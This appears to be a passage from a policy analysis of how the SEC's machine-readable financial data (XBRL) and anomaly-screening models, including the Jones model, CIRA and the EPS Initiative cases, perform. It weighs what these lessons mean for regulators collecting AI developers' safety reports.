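Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, studied the footnotes to financial statements, where companies break down items such as debts and taxes. Once companies had to tag every figure in their footnotes, they added more figures than similar companies that did not yet have to tag theirs, even though the SEC had not asked for any new information.

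Blankespoor attributes the increase to companies expecting more people to read their footnotes. If few readers get as far as the footnote on debt, a company has little reason to list the interest rate and due date of each loan. Once software can put that footnote next to those of five competitors, a missing interest rate is obvious. An earlier version of her paper supports this explanation. It found that the increase was larger at companies with complicated businesses or volatile earnings, and smaller at those whose shareholders were mostly institutions, which could already cope with untagged footnotes.

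Such pressure could be useful in AI safety. If four developers reported how many hours outside testers had spent on a model, a fifth would find it awkward to leave that field empty. But Blankespoor counted figures, and a company can disclose more figures without disclosing anything important.

Kim, Kim and Lim (2019) found that XBRL restrained earnings management, as Hirshleifer and Ma note in their review of earlier work. Earnings management is when managers use the freedom that accounting rules give them to make profits look higher or steadier. That effect of XBRL is closer to what a safety regulator would want, because the companies changed how they reported and not only how much.

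There is less agreement on whether accounts became more comparable. The SEC cites some work in favour and lists Dhole and colleagues (2015) as contrary evidence. A shared tag does not make two companies use the same accounting method. Suppose two hauliers each buy a $100,000 lorry. One spreads the cost evenly over ten years and records $10,000 of depreciation in the first year, while the other writes off more at the start and records $20,000. Both use the correct tag for depreciation, so software will line the figures up, but they differ only because the methods differ. Two AI developers could likewise use the same tag for test scores obtained with different harnesses (the software and settings used to run a test).

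### Errors and unnecessary custom tags

Early XBRL filings often contained errors. Debreceny and others, cited by Bhattacharya and colleagues, compared every tagged filing up to September 2009 with the company's printed accounts. They found errors in about 25% of the filings, with an average of seven errors per filing. The filers were the largest companies in the country and had large finance departments.

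The error rate is much lower when measured per tag. By 2010, errors affected about 1% of tags, and software could easily fix most of them, for example by reversing a wrong sign. Both figures can be true because a filing contains many tags. If a filing has 200 tags, each with an independent 1% chance of error, it has only about a 13% chance of being free of errors. A 1% error rate is tolerable for an investor who wants one figure, but someone who searches thousands of filings for unusual values will keep finding typing mistakes.

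Companies also created tags they did not need. Debreceny and colleagues found that 40% of the custom tags in a set of filings from April 2009 to June 2010 duplicated one of the more than 15,000 items already in the official taxonomy. The duplicates probably did harm beyond making the data untidy, since *Information Processing Costs and Firms' Investment Efficiency* links custom tags to worse investment decisions by the companies that use them, and standard tags to better ones.

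Since then, companies have had validation rules and EDGAR's warnings to help them. SEC staff have also written to individual companies about their tagging and published observations on data quality, custom tags and common mistakes in fund data. Bhattacharya and colleagues thought in 2018 that reliability had "likely improved". The SEC's June 2026 report to Congress describes the rules and the letters but does not give a current error rate, so readers cannot tell from it how much either has reduced errors. An agency that collects AI safety data could avoid this gap by checking a random sample of filings by hand each year and publishing the error rate.

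### What tagging costs

In 2014 the House Financial Services Committee backed a bill to exempt companies with annual revenue below $250 million from XBRL for five years. The exemption would have covered roughly 60% of US public companies, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* (2016). Supporters argued that tagging cost these companies more than it was worth. The full House passed a new version in February 2016, but the White House threatened a veto. Small companies still have to tag their accounts.

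Estimates of the cost vary widely, as the figures in the SEC's 2026 report show:

| Who made the estimate | Companies covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and XBRL US, 2018 | 1,032 smaller companies | Median of $2,500 a year when a contractor does all the work |
| Nasdaq, 2018 | 139 Nasdaq-listed and other companies | Median of $7,500 per quarterly report |
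| SEC, 2023 | Smaller filers | Typically $1,500 to $5,000 a year for outside services or software |
| SEC, 2023 | Larger filers | Typically $5,000 to $30,000 a year for outside services or software |
| SEC staff, 2022, kept in 2025 | Average company | 53 hours of staff time per filing |
| XBRL US, 2025 | 26 companies | About 22 hours of staff time per filing |

The two surveys from 2018 seem to contradict each other. Three quarterly reports at $7,500 each cost $22,500 a year, nine times the AICPA figure, and that excludes tagging the annual report. The SEC suggests that the Nasdaq sample included many larger companies, whose accounts are longer and need more tags. Four reports at $7,500 would cost $30,000, the top of the SEC's range for larger filers.

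Both surveys are out of date. Companies answered them before they had to use Inline XBRL, and before the SEC required tags on the cover page and elsewhere. Costs also tend to fall as companies gain experience. For small companies, they dropped by 45% between 2014 and 2017, according to the survey by the AICPA and XBRL US.

The estimates of staff time are per filing, so the gap between them grows over a year. A company that files three quarterly reports and one annual report would spend 212 hours a year (just over five 40-hour weeks) by the SEC's estimate and 88 hours (just over two weeks) by XBRL US's. The SEC kept its higher figure because the 26 companies might not be typical.

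It matters who paid for the research. XBRL US, which promotes the standard, was involved in both surveys that produced low figures. Nasdaq, which lists many of the companies that bear the cost, sent its higher figure to the SEC when the agency asked for views on quarterly reporting.

The same caution applies to accounts of the benefits. XBRL International's *The SEC tots up the value of tagged data* (2026) says the research shows a more level playing field between large and small investors, but it omits the contrary studies in the SEC's footnotes. A summary by XBRL US (2026) also omits them, though it does say that the gains go largely to people who use the data, while companies and the SEC pay most of the costs.

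The SEC cites research that links XBRL to lower audit fees, cheaper borrowing and more liquid shares for the companies that use it. Some of the gains may favour larger companies. Du and Wu (2018), for example, found that larger filers published their reports sooner after adopting XBRL, but the smallest category of filer did not.

Even the highest cost in the table, $30,000, would be trivial for a large AI developer. It is 0.006% of $500 million, the revenue at which the heavier duties in the three state laws begin. Cost would be a bigger concern for the regulator. The SEC has to write and update taxonomies, adapt EDGAR and load the data into its own systems, but it can spread that work over thousands of filers. A state office would have to do much of the same work for perhaps a dozen.

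### Investors trade on the data, but regulators do not

Most of the evidence for XBRL concerns prices and trading. A fund that finds an overlooked figure in a footnote can profit by buying or selling the shares, so many people have a reason to search. The price becomes more accurate even if each of them finds only a little. They can also be wrong fairly often and still profit, as long as they are right slightly more often than the market.

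A regulator has to pick out a particular company and defend its choice. Prices can become more accurate on average without helping the SEC do this. The SEC says tagged data helps its staff assess risks, write rules and investigate companies, but its report does not measure how much time they save.

Other public bodies also use the data for purposes other than trading. FASB staff have used it in more than 200 research projects. A regulator could similarly use AI safety reports to learn, for instance, which dangerous capabilities developers rarely test for, even if it never caught a false statement.

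The price effects have no real counterpart in AI safety. A listed developer's share price mostly reflects expected profits, and no market prices the risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. The changes in companies' behaviour are more relevant. Blankespoor looked at which types of footnote had grown and concluded that regulators, as well as investors and other market participants, help to monitor what companies disclose.

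In finance, companies know that analysts, journalists and competitors can read their tagged accounts. But some of the most sensitive AI safety documents, including summaries of risks from internal use, go to a state agency in confidence. Developers would feel pressure to fill in those reports properly only if they expected the agency's staff to read and compare them.

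## How does the SEC screen filings for accounting anomalies?

In 2025 the SEC had just under 300 people to review the disclosures of more than 7,400 companies, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025). They cannot read every report closely every year. Anomaly screening helps them choose which to read by ranking filings by how far they depart from the norm. The method the SEC has described in most detail compares a company's profit with its cash. It could detect a fraud like the one at Harrow Tools, the invented company that recorded $5 million of fictitious sales and whose accounts still added up.

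### The gap between profit and cash

A company normally records a sale when it delivers the goods, even if the customer pays later. If Harrow delivers $1 million of tools in December and the customer pays in February, the sale counts towards this year's profit but the cash arrives next year. Depreciation also makes profit differ from cash flow, because Harrow pays for a machine upfront but deducts the cost from its profit over several years.

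Accountants call the adjustments that create these gaps *accruals*. A company's total accruals for a year are its profit minus the cash its operations brought in. The total is often negative at companies with a lot of equipment, because depreciation lowers profit without using cash that year.

Some accruals follow almost mechanically from the accounting rules, but *discretionary* accruals depend on managers' judgement. *The SEC's Renewed Focus on Accounting Fraud* (Boyle, Boyle and Carpenter, 2014) gives examples such as the revenue to recognise on a half-finished construction project and the likely cost of warranty repairs. Managers also estimate how much of the money customers owe will never be paid. If Harrow's managers cut that estimate from $900,000 to $400,000, profit rises by $500,000 and no cash moves. Managers may sometimes lower profit in a good year by setting aside too much for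 unpaid bills, then set aside too little in a bad year, so that earnings look steadier than they are.

Much earnings management is legal. In *Risk Modeling at the SEC*, a 2012 speech, Craig Lewis, then the SEC's chief economist, stressed that the term covers both fraud and aggressive choices that the accounting rules allow. Even a perfect measure of discretionary accruals would therefore not identify which companies had broken the law.

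### The Jones model, worked through

Anyone can calculate a company's total accruals from its accounts, but companies don't report how much of the total is discretionary. In 1991 the accounting researcher Jennifer Jones published a way to estimate the discretionary part. She was studying companies that had a reason to look unprofitable, because the government was deciding whether to protect them from imports.

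Her model predicts a normal level of accruals from two facts about a company. One is the change in its revenue, because unpaid customer bills, stock and unpaid supplier bills tend to grow with sales. The other is its property, plant and equipment, which largely determines its depreciation. The model treats whatever these facts do not explain as discretionary:

TAₜ / Aₜ₋₁ = α(1 / Aₜ₋₁) + β₁(ΔREVₜ / Aₜ₋₁) + β₂(PPEₜ / Aₜ₋₁) + εₜ

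Suppose Harrow's real revenue rises by $10 million and the fictitious sales add another $5 million. Harrow reports a profit of $10.8 million, but its operations brought in only $8 million of cash, so its total accruals are $2.8 million.

| Symbol | Meaning | Harrow's value |
|---|---|---|
| TAₜ | Total accruals this year | $2.8 million |
| Aₜ₋₁ | Total assets at the end of last year | $80 million |
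| ΔREVₜ | Change in revenue since last year | $15 million |
| PPEₜ | Property, plant and equipment, before depreciation | $60 million |
| α | Accruals unrelated to growth or equipment | $0.4 million |
| β₁ | Accruals for each extra dollar of revenue | 0.10 |
| β₂ | Accruals for each dollar of equipment | −0.06 |
| εₜ | The residual, which the model cannot explain | To be calculated |

The values of α, β₁ and β₂ come from a regression, which finds the values that best fit a set of data. Researchers use data from other companies in the same industry or from the company's own earlier years. The values here are invented to illustrate what a regression on other toolmakers might produce.

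Every term in the equation is divided by last year's assets, so it is easier to work in millions of dollars and divide at the end. Harrow's normal accruals are 0.4 + (0.10 × 15) − (0.06 × 60) = −1.7. Its actual accruals are 2.8, so the residual is 2.8 − (−1.7) = 4.5. Dividing that $4.5 million by last year's assets of $80 million gives an εₜ of about 5.6%. The division makes companies of different sizes comparable, since an unexplained $4.5 million would be trivial at a company with $80 billion of assets.

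Whether 5.6% is suspicious depends on the other toolmakers' residuals. Harrow will be near the top of the list if nearly all of them are within 2% of zero, but it will not stand out if residuals of 8% are common.

The model detected $4.5 million of the $5 million fraud. It missed the rest because the fictitious sales also increased Harrow's revenue growth, and the model predicts higher accruals for a growing company. In 1995 Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney proposed a correction known as the modified Jones model. They reasoned that managers can manipulate credit sales more easily than cash sales, so they subtracted the increase in receivables (the money customers owe) from the increase in revenue. If Harrow's receivables rose by $6 million, $1 million of it from genuine sales, the revenue growth used in the model is 15 − 6 = $9 million, normal accruals are −$2.3 million, and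 the residual is $5.1 million. That is slightly more than the fraud because the correction also subtracts the $1 million from genuine credit sales.

A more serious weakness of both versions is that the residual includes everything the model leaves out, and a company can have unusual accruals for good reasons. A large genuine order that Harrow ships in the last week of December would also raise profit before any cash arrived. If the customer pays in February, the order looks the same in this year's accounts as a fictitious one. Lewis acknowledged a perception among academics that the standard models often fail to identify earnings management reliably.

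### What the Accounting Quality Model added

The SEC's answer was the Accounting Quality Model, which Lewis described while his staff were still developing it. The Jones model puts everything it cannot explain into the residual. The SEC's model also includes facts that might explain why a company would manage its earnings, or that suggest it is already doing so. The SEC has not published the equation, but from Lewis's description it has roughly this structure:

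total accruals = normal factors + risk indicators + risk inducers + unexplained remainder

*Risk indicators* are directly associated with earnings management. Lewis gave the example of a company that chooses accounting policies that show shareholders high profits and tax treatments that show the tax authorities low ones. Another is a high proportion of off-balance-sheet transactions. Conflict with the auditor may also be an indicator, and the SEC can measure it by changes of auditor or delays in publishing results.

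*Risk inducers* are conditions that give managers a motive to manipulate earnings, such as losing market share or earning less than competitors. Managers who think the trouble is temporary may inflate this year's earnings at the expense of later ones.

These facts could help distinguish Harrow from an honest company with a large December order. If Harrow has also replaced its auditor and lost customers to a rival, its high accruals are more suspicious. But each fact alone is weak evidence. Boyle and colleagues cite a study of frauds between 1998 and 2007, in which only 26% of the fraudulent companies changed auditors, compared with 12% of the others. Lewis also noted that most companies have legitimate reasons to keep transactions off the balance sheet.

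The model compares each company with others in its industry, because an airline and a software company will have very different accruals even if both report honestly. Lewis wanted it to show whether a company's accounts "stick out from the pack". He recognised that companies in an industry may resemble each other because of the nature of their business or because they have made similar accounting choices. A comparison with peers can therefore miss a problem that the whole industry shares, such as every toolmaker underestimating its warranty costs by the same amount.

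Lewis's staff tested the model against past enforcement actions over financial reporting, a common test in academic research, and adjusted it using the experience of SEC reviewers and investigators. The test is biased because it can only show whether a model recognises the kinds of misconduct the SEC has already caught.

Lewis told his audience that the SEC had not built a model that can "detect fraud", and added "Far from it." He also warned that a badly designed model could produce many false positives, which would waste SEC staff's time and burden companies that had done nothing wrong. The press still called the model "Robocop", perhaps partly because it could process a filing automatically and produce a report within 24 hours.

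### From accruals to more than 200 measures

By 2015 the SEC had turned the Accounting Quality Model into a broader system called Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment, or CIRA. Mark Flannery, then the SEC's chief economist, described CIRA as the earlier model "on steroids" in FEI Daily's *DERA, CIRA, and XBRL at the SEC* (2015). Its roughly 100 metrics included accruals, standard financial ratios such as profit relative to assets, shareholder returns, and information about the board. Staff could choose a group of similar companies on a dashboard and compare them on any of these measures.

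By October 2016, the number of metrics had grown to more than 230, according to *Has Big Data Made Us Lazy?*, a speech by Scott Bauguess, then the SEC's deputy chief economist. They included measures of auditor activity, tax treatment and unusually smooth earnings. A long list helps staff look at a company from several angles, but it also produces more flags by chance. If a system flagged the most extreme 1% of companies on each of 230 metrics, the average company would have 2.3 flags, so staff would need to know which combinations mattered.

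Flannery said in 2015 that CIRA's data came mainly from commercial databases, with only some XBRL figures. The Journal of Accountancy's *What accounting fraud risk factors will attract SEC’s attention?* (2013) had described the Accounting Quality Model as analysing XBRL data. Anomaly screening needs figures in defined fields, but the companies themselves do not have to tag them.

Flannery expected XBRL to supply more of the data as companies filed more years of tagged accounts. XBRL's main advantage was that it covered small companies, which commercial databases often omitted because their customers had little interest in them. With XBRL, the SEC could publish the financial statements of about a third more companies than before. The SEC started with someone else's database. An agency that oversees AI developers probably could not do the same unless a research group or company had already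 built one from the developers' reports.

### Looking for anomalies in prose

The SEC has also screened text, which makes up most of an AI safety report. *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* (Bauguess, 2017) describes a two-stage system for screening investment advisers' filings. In the first stage, software groups words that tend to occur together into topics that no one has defined in advance. It then measures how much of each filing concerns each topic and counts words with negative financial meanings. These measures show which advisers write unusual filings.

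The second stage adds the results of past SEC examinations. A machine-learning program identifies which unusual patterns appeared in the filings of advisers with problems and scores new filings. In tests on past data, the system was five times better than random selection at finding language that might justify a referral to enforcement staff. It also produced false positives, often because an adviser had an innocent reason for writing differently.

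SEC researchers used similar methods on the filings of public companies that had faced enforcement actions over their financial reporting. These companies devoted less of their text to discussing their performance than other companies did. An unusual omission can therefore be worth investigating even when every sentence is true. But an investigator can't learn from the score what the company left out or why.

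### The staff tools of 2026

In its June 2026 report to Congress, the SEC describes three internal programs for analysing machine-readable data. Filer Profile summarises a company's financial and audit data, highlights figures or topics that may be high-risk, and links to the sources. Financial Statement Query Viewer lets staff compare tagged numbers and text across companies and years, follow changes in a company's footnotes, and share searches with colleagues. iView, which SEC staff built on a free public viewer for tagged documents, can also chart a figure over time and compare it with a benchmark.

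A reviewer might use all three on Harrow. Filer Profile could highlight a jump in receivables. She could use Financial Statement Query Viewer to see whether other toolmakers had a similar jump, and iView to check whether Harrow had changed its description of when it records a sale. These programs mostly help someone investigate a question. Only the highlighting in Filer Profile resembles the automatic ranking that Lewis described, and the SEC does not explain how the highlighting works.

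The list includes neither the Accounting Quality Model nor CIRA, so it is unclear whether the SEC still uses either. CIRA may have continued under another name or inside Filer Profile. It may also be missing from the list because so much of its data came from commercial sources.

The SEC deliberately withholds other details. In 2013, officials would not give the exact formula of the Accounting Quality Model, and Boyle and colleagues explain that the SEC keeps the main variables secret so that the model remains useful for surveillance. A company that knew the threshold for suspicious accruals could stay just below it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how many honest companies the model flags or how many frauds it misses, so researchers have to test published models instead.

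### From a flag to a letter or an investigation

A high score can affect when the SEC reviews a company and what the reviewer looks at. The Journal of Accountancy reported that Lewis told accountants in 2013 he hoped reviewers would start every review with the model's results. A deviation might lead only to a comment letter, or it might be a sign that the company was trying to distort its financial results.

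In a comment letter, staff ask the company to explain or improve its disclosure. They might ask Harrow why its receivables grew so much faster than its sales. Harrow may have a good explanation, such as longer payment terms for a new customer. Before sending a letter, staff consider whether the answer would matter to someone trying to understand the company or decide whether to invest.

To prove fraud, according to Bauguess, the SEC has to establish a misrepresentation or omission, its importance to investors, a connection with the purchase or sale of securities, and intent or knowledge of wrongdoing. Harrow's $4.5 million residual proves none of these. Investigators would need delivery records, emails or a witness who knew that the customers did not exist. In 2017 Bauguess said that a machine-learning prediction "cannot – and should not – be the sole basis of an enforcement action".

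Scores are more useful when combined with other information. If a former Harrow employee reports false invoices, an investigator knows what to look for and can immediately check whether the accounts fit the allegation. Harrow's unusual accruals also give her a reason to take the tip seriously.

The SEC says little about how often this screening leads to a case. Its June 2026 report mentions an action brought in 2023 and an investigation into cybersecurity disclosures that led to charges against four companies in October 2024. Staff analysed machine-readable data during both investigations, but the SEC does not say that a screening model started either one.

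Most reviews do not depend on a flag at all. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the SEC to review each company at least once every three years. Staff can choose to review a company more often, and the Act tells them to consider six factors:

- a material restatement of past results
- an unusually volatile share price
- a very large market value
- for emerging companies, disparities in the ratio of share price to earnings
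- operations that significantly affect a sector of the economy
- anything else the SEC considers relevant

Only the last factor could obviously include an accruals score. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that just one of the nine industry offices consistently recorded which factors led it to choose a company for review. The guidance on choosing companies had been in draft since 2017 and covered only market value. Without better records, the SEC would struggle to determine how often a model's score prompted a review, or whether those reviews found more problems than routine ones. Managers agreed to require staff to record their reasons and planned to change the policy by February 2026.

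Staff also doubt how much of the work software can take over. Only 24 of the 109 employees who answered the Inspector General's survey thought the filing process could be automated in whole or in part. They suggested automating tasks such as searching for information and calculating ratios, and leaving professional judgement to people. Flannery made a similar point about CIRA, which he called useless without expert staff. The SEC can draw on its Division of Economic and Risk Analysis, which has about 170 people, most of them with doctorates in economics, finance or related subjects, according to *How DERA Helps with Rulemaking (and More)* (2026).

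### What the method needs

Accruals screening needs many similar companies. The Jones regression estimates three numbers, α, β₁ and β₂. With data from only three companies, it usually fits all of them exactly, so every residual is zero and even a fraudulent company looks normal. Each additional company makes the estimate of normal accruals more reliable. The SEC can compare thousands of companies, but a regulator of frontier AI has perhaps a dozen developers.

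The companies also have to mean the same thing by each item, which a shared tag does not ensure. Flannery said that comparability comes from the accounting rules, not from XBRL. Where the rules let companies choose a method, a difference in accounting can look like a difference in behaviour in a regression.

A long history of filings shows whether a company's accruals are unusual by its own past standards. It also gives frauds time to come to light, so researchers can test whether a model would have flagged them. Bauguess contrasted fraud detection with online shopping, where a retailer knows what every customer bought. The SEC knows only about discovered frauds, so a company that appears honest in the data may have avoided detection.

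Finally, screening requires someone with an idea of what is normal and what might go wrong. Soon after the financial crisis began, SEC staff counted mentions of credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's default, in old company filings to see whether the counts could have given an early warning. Three banks mentioned the contracts in 1998 and more than 100 companies had done so by 2004, but the big increase came only in 2009, after the damage. Even an earlier increase would have helped only if someone had already thought to count those mentions.

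Jones had reason to expect accruals to rise with sales and fall with the amount of equipment, so she could estimate normal accruals. AI regulators have no accepted formula for, say, how many hours outside testers should spend on a model of a given size. Software could show that one developer reported 40 hours and another 400, but not which figure was abnormal.

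## How often does screening find misreporting?

The SEC has charged six companies after searching thousands of filings for signs of managed earnings. It has not published how many companies the search flagged or how many of those had done nothing wrong, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. The available evidence comes from the cases, the SEC's reports to Congress and academic tests of similar models.

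### Earnings that just reach the next cent

All six cases came from the EPS Initiative, a project of the SEC's enforcement division. EPS, or earnings per share, is a company's profit divided by its number of shares. Analysts forecast each company's EPS every quarter, and managers badly want to match the average forecast, known as the consensus.

Companies report earnings per share in whole cents. AlixPartners' *Four Is the Loneliest Number* gives the example of 22.4 cents, which is rounded down to 22, and 22.5 cents, which is rounded up to 23. Suppose Harrow Tools has 12 million shares and earns $2,688,000 in a quarter, which is 22.4 cents a share. If analysts expect 23 cents, Harrow needs only another $12,000 of profit to report that figure. Its managers could add that much by slightly lowering their estimate of unpaid bills.

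The Jones model would not detect the $12,000, which is 0.015% of Harrow's assets, whereas Harrow's fictitious sales produced a residual of 5.6%. But if managers at many companies do this, results that end in four tenths of a cent should be rarer than expected by chance.

*Quadrophobia* (Nadya Malenko, Joseph Grundfest and Yao Shen, 2022) found that the digit 4 appears less often than expected in the tenths place of quarterly earnings. Validea's *Look For The Number 4 in Quarterly Earnings* gives a rate of 8.7% in a sample of more than 15,000 companies. If all ten digits were equally likely, the rate would be 10%, so roughly one in eight of the expected 4s is missing.

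The researchers also scored individual companies on their history of avoiding 4s. The score predicted later restatements (corrections to published accounts), SEC enforcement actions and class-action lawsuits. Companies avoided 4s more when their executives' pay depended more on the share price and when they expected to break the terms of their loans. Both conditions could plausibly motivate rounding up.

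The link with SEC enforcement is weaker evidence than it looks. By June 2018 enforcement officials had asked at least 10 companies about adjustments that could have raised their EPS, according to an unnamed person cited in BloombergQuint's *Better to Round Up Than Down* (2018). That inquiry grew out of an earlier version of the research. Once the SEC investigates companies because of their missing 4s, missing 4s will predict SEC actions even if they are a poor guide to misconduct. Restatements and class actions are a better test because people outside the SEC usually start them.

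A single company's digits are weak evidence of misreporting. *SEC Continues Enforcement Under Its EPS Initiative*, by the consultancy StoneTurn, speculates that Healthcare Services Group, the third company charged, may have attracted attention because it rounded up in 12 of 19 quarters. An honest company has about an even chance of rounding up each quarter, so it would round up at least 12 times in 19 about 18% of the time. Among 5,000 honest companies, about 900 would round up at least that often. The SEC must have used other information as well, such as whether the extra cent let a company meet analysts' consensus forecast.

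### The six cases

The SEC (2020) announced the first two settlements on 28 September 2020. Interface, a carpet manufacturer, paid $5 million. Its accountants had made manual adjustments without proper support, often when internal forecasts showed the company would probably miss the consensus. The adjustments added 2 to 4 cents to EPS in each of five consecutive quarters, according to Covington's *SEC Targets Small Accounting Adjustments in First Enforcement Actions Under Earnings-Per-Share Initiative* (2020).

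Fulton Financial paid $1.5 million over one cent of earnings per share. The bank earned fees for collecting mortgage payments and had set aside $1.3 million in case its rights to those fees lost value. It kept this allowance for two quarters in which it was already on course to meet the consensus forecast, then reversed it in a quarter when it would otherwise have fallen short. The allowance contradicted the valuation method that Fulton described in the same filings. A reader could in principle have found that contradiction without internal documents, so Fulton's case is the closest of the six to the kind of check that an AI regulator might run on a safety report.

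| Company | Settled | What the SEC found |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | September 2020 | Unsupported manual adjustments that raised income |
| Fulton Financial | September 2020 | An allowance that contradicted the bank's published method |
| Healthcare Services Group | August 2021 | Late recording of losses from lawsuits |
| Rollins | April 2022 | Unsupported cuts to reserves |
| Surgalign | August 2022 | Future orders shipped early to bring revenue forward |
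| Gentex | February 2023 | A reduced provision for staff bonuses, among other things |

Healthcare Services Group paid $6 million. The head of enforcement said the EPS Initiative had uncovered the company's violations (SEC, 2021). Rollins, a pest control company, agreed to an $8 million settlement, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Announces Settled Enforcement Action Alleging Management Of Earnings Figures* (2022). Johnston, Fike and Mitsch, in *The SEC Closes the Cookie Jar*, count the Rollins case as the initiative's fourth action.

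The Gentex case shows how much work investigators still had to do after the screening. In October 2015 the company's chief accounting officer set aside $300,000 for a new bonus plan. The next day he realised that this would push the quarter's EPS below the consensus forecast of 27 cents, so he cut the amount to $100,000. When the chief financial officer asked about the plan, the accounting officer replied by email that he "had to reduce in order to keep .27 per share", as Cooley's *SEC Enforcement's "EPS Initiative" Chalks Up Another One* (2023) recounts. Gentex paid $4 million. Investigators could have used software to find that the company met the forecast exactly, but they needed the email to learn why.

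The six cases show that screening can help find misreporting that an ordinary reader would miss. They involved small adjustments. The SEC did not accuse Fulton of fraud, and its fraud charge against Interface was based on negligence. The initiative was designed to find earnings pushed just over a threshold, so its record doesn't show how well the SEC would detect a company that invented its customers.

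The number six can't be turned into a success rate either. BloombergQuint's figure of at least 10 companies dates from two years before the first case, and the SEC may have questioned many more since. The SEC does not announce when it closes an inquiry because it found an innocent explanation. Cooley also mentions earnings-management cases against American Renal, VMware and Kraft Heinz in 2021 and 2022, which it does not attribute to the initiative. Screening was therefore probably only one of the ways the SEC found such cases, even while the initiative was active.

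### What the SEC credits to machine-readable data

The Financial Data Transparency Act requires the SEC to tell Congress twice a year which enforcement actions resulted from machine-readable data. These reports should be the best record of what tagging has contributed, but they have become less informative.

In 2023 SEC staff wrote that machine-readable data had allowed them to review the finances of thousands of companies, and credited this work with the charges against six. Dunshee (2023), in *XBRL*, quotes the passage and concludes that XBRL made it possible to detect such small adjustments. That probably overstates the role of tags, since Malenko and colleagues found the missing 4s without them, using Compustat, a commercial database. Tagged filings may still have made the SEC's search easier or broader.

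The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2024) named the six companies. The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2025), published in December, omitted all six from its list. The SEC's June 2026 report repeats the shorter list, with one action from 2023 and four from October 2024. The SEC does not explain the change. It may have wanted to list only recent cases, although it dropped Gentex, from February 2023, and kept a case from August 2023.

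In the August 2023 case, the SEC found that a subsidiary of Grupo Aval, a Colombian banking group, had helped arrange about $28 million in bribes for a highway contract (*Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, 2023). The people involved used sham invoices and contracts for work nobody did, and the joint venture building the road recorded the bribes as legitimate expenses. Grupo Aval then included those expenses in the accounts it filed in the United States.

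Like Harrow's fictitious sales, these false expenses can pass every arithmetic test. The SEC does not explain in its order how the investigation began, but BNN Bloomberg's *Billionaire Sarmiento's Companies to Pay $60 Million in US Graft Probe* connects the investigation to the scandal around Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company that admitted bribing officials across Latin America. Investigators therefore had a strong lead that did not depend on Grupo Aval's tags. In its 2024 report, the SEC described a modest role for tagged data, which staff used in "background due diligence" to see changes between periods more quickly.

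The four cases from October 2024 concerned what companies had told investors about a cyberattack. Hackers had compromised Orion, a program sold by the software company SolarWinds, and used it to enter customers' systems. According to the SEC's announcement, reproduced in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Dissent, 2024), the agency investigated public companies that the attack might have affected. Unisys paid $4 million, and Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast each paid about $1 million.

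Unisys had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data. Check Point had also described the risk only in generic terms. Avaya and Mimecast disclosed that hackers had got in but left out important details, as Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* explains. Avaya, for example, admitted that the hackers had read a limited number of emails but did not mention that they had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage.

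None of these four statements would look odd beside other companies' filings. Most companies describe cyberattacks as something that might happen, and for most of them that is accurate. Unisys's wording was misleading because its network had already been hacked. To find such a case, the SEC had to start with a list of companies that might have been hacked and compare their disclosures with the facts. Tagged data could help staff collect the disclosures, but the SEC didn't adopt its requirement to tag cybersecurity descriptions until July 2023, well after all four companies had learned of the intrusions. The SEC does not say which machine-readable data its staff analysed or what they found in it.

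The SEC has attributed six cases to a search for accounting anomalies, all before March 2023. The five actions on its current list appear, from the known facts, to have come from a bribery scandal and a cyberattack instead. The SEC still tells Congress that the alleged violations would have been significantly harder to detect and pursue without machine-readable data. That may be true, but the agency has an interest in showing that a system it requires companies to pay for is useful.

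### The fall in enforcement in 2025

The SEC started 10 accounting and auditing actions in 2025, 68% fewer than in 2024 and about a fifth of the average for the previous eight years. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* ties the decline to a change of leadership. Gary Gensler resigned as chair on 20 January and Paul Atkins took over in April. The agency imposed 98% of the year's $31 million in settlements during the three weeks before Gensler left, and started only four of the 10 actions after Atkins was sworn in.

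Enforcement often slows when a new administration arrives, but this drop was unusually steep. The SEC started 17 actions in 2017 after Jay Clayton became chair and 30 in 2021 after Gensler did. Margaret Ryan, the enforcement director, said in February 2026 that she cared more about the quality and impact of investigations than about "chasing numbers".

The number of cases the SEC brings depends on how many leads it chooses to pursue, and whether a flag leads to a charge can depend on who chairs the agency. Case counts are therefore a poor measure of a screening system. A 68% fall in cases within a year does not mean that the SEC's software became that much worse at finding suspicious accounts, and a rise would not prove that the software is good.

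### How accurate are the published models?

Researchers can test models whose formulas are public. *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (Dechow, Ge and colleagues, 2011) studied companies that the SEC had accused of misstating their accounts and combined warning signs into an "F-score". The signs include high accruals, fast-growing receivables and a large share of assets whose value managers can easily adjust. A company with a score of 1 is as likely as the average company to have misstated its accounts, and one with a score of 2 is twice as likely.

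At a threshold of 1, the simplest version flagged roughly two-thirds of the misstated company-years but also more than a third of the others. A higher threshold would produce fewer false positives but miss more misstatements.

*Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach* (Bao, Ke and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that uses 28 figures taken directly from company accounts instead of ratios that accountants had designed. The model gave a randomly chosen fraudulent company-year a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one 72.5% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a model based on the ratios of Dechow and colleagues and 50% for guessing.

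Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning in the Detection of Accounting Fraud*, disputed the comparison. Many frauds last several years, and a program trained on the first two years of a fraud and tested on the third may do well simply by recognising the company. Bao and colleagues had tried to prevent this, but Walker argued that they had labelled some long frauds as separate cases, so the problem remained. Bao and colleagues published a correction in 2022. Even at face value, their original result was a gain of about five percentage points over a much simpler model.

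Both teams used SEC enforcement actions to identify which companies had misreported, so their results, like the SEC's own tests, are biased towards frauds the SEC has already caught. Finding a new kind of fraud would not improve a model's score.

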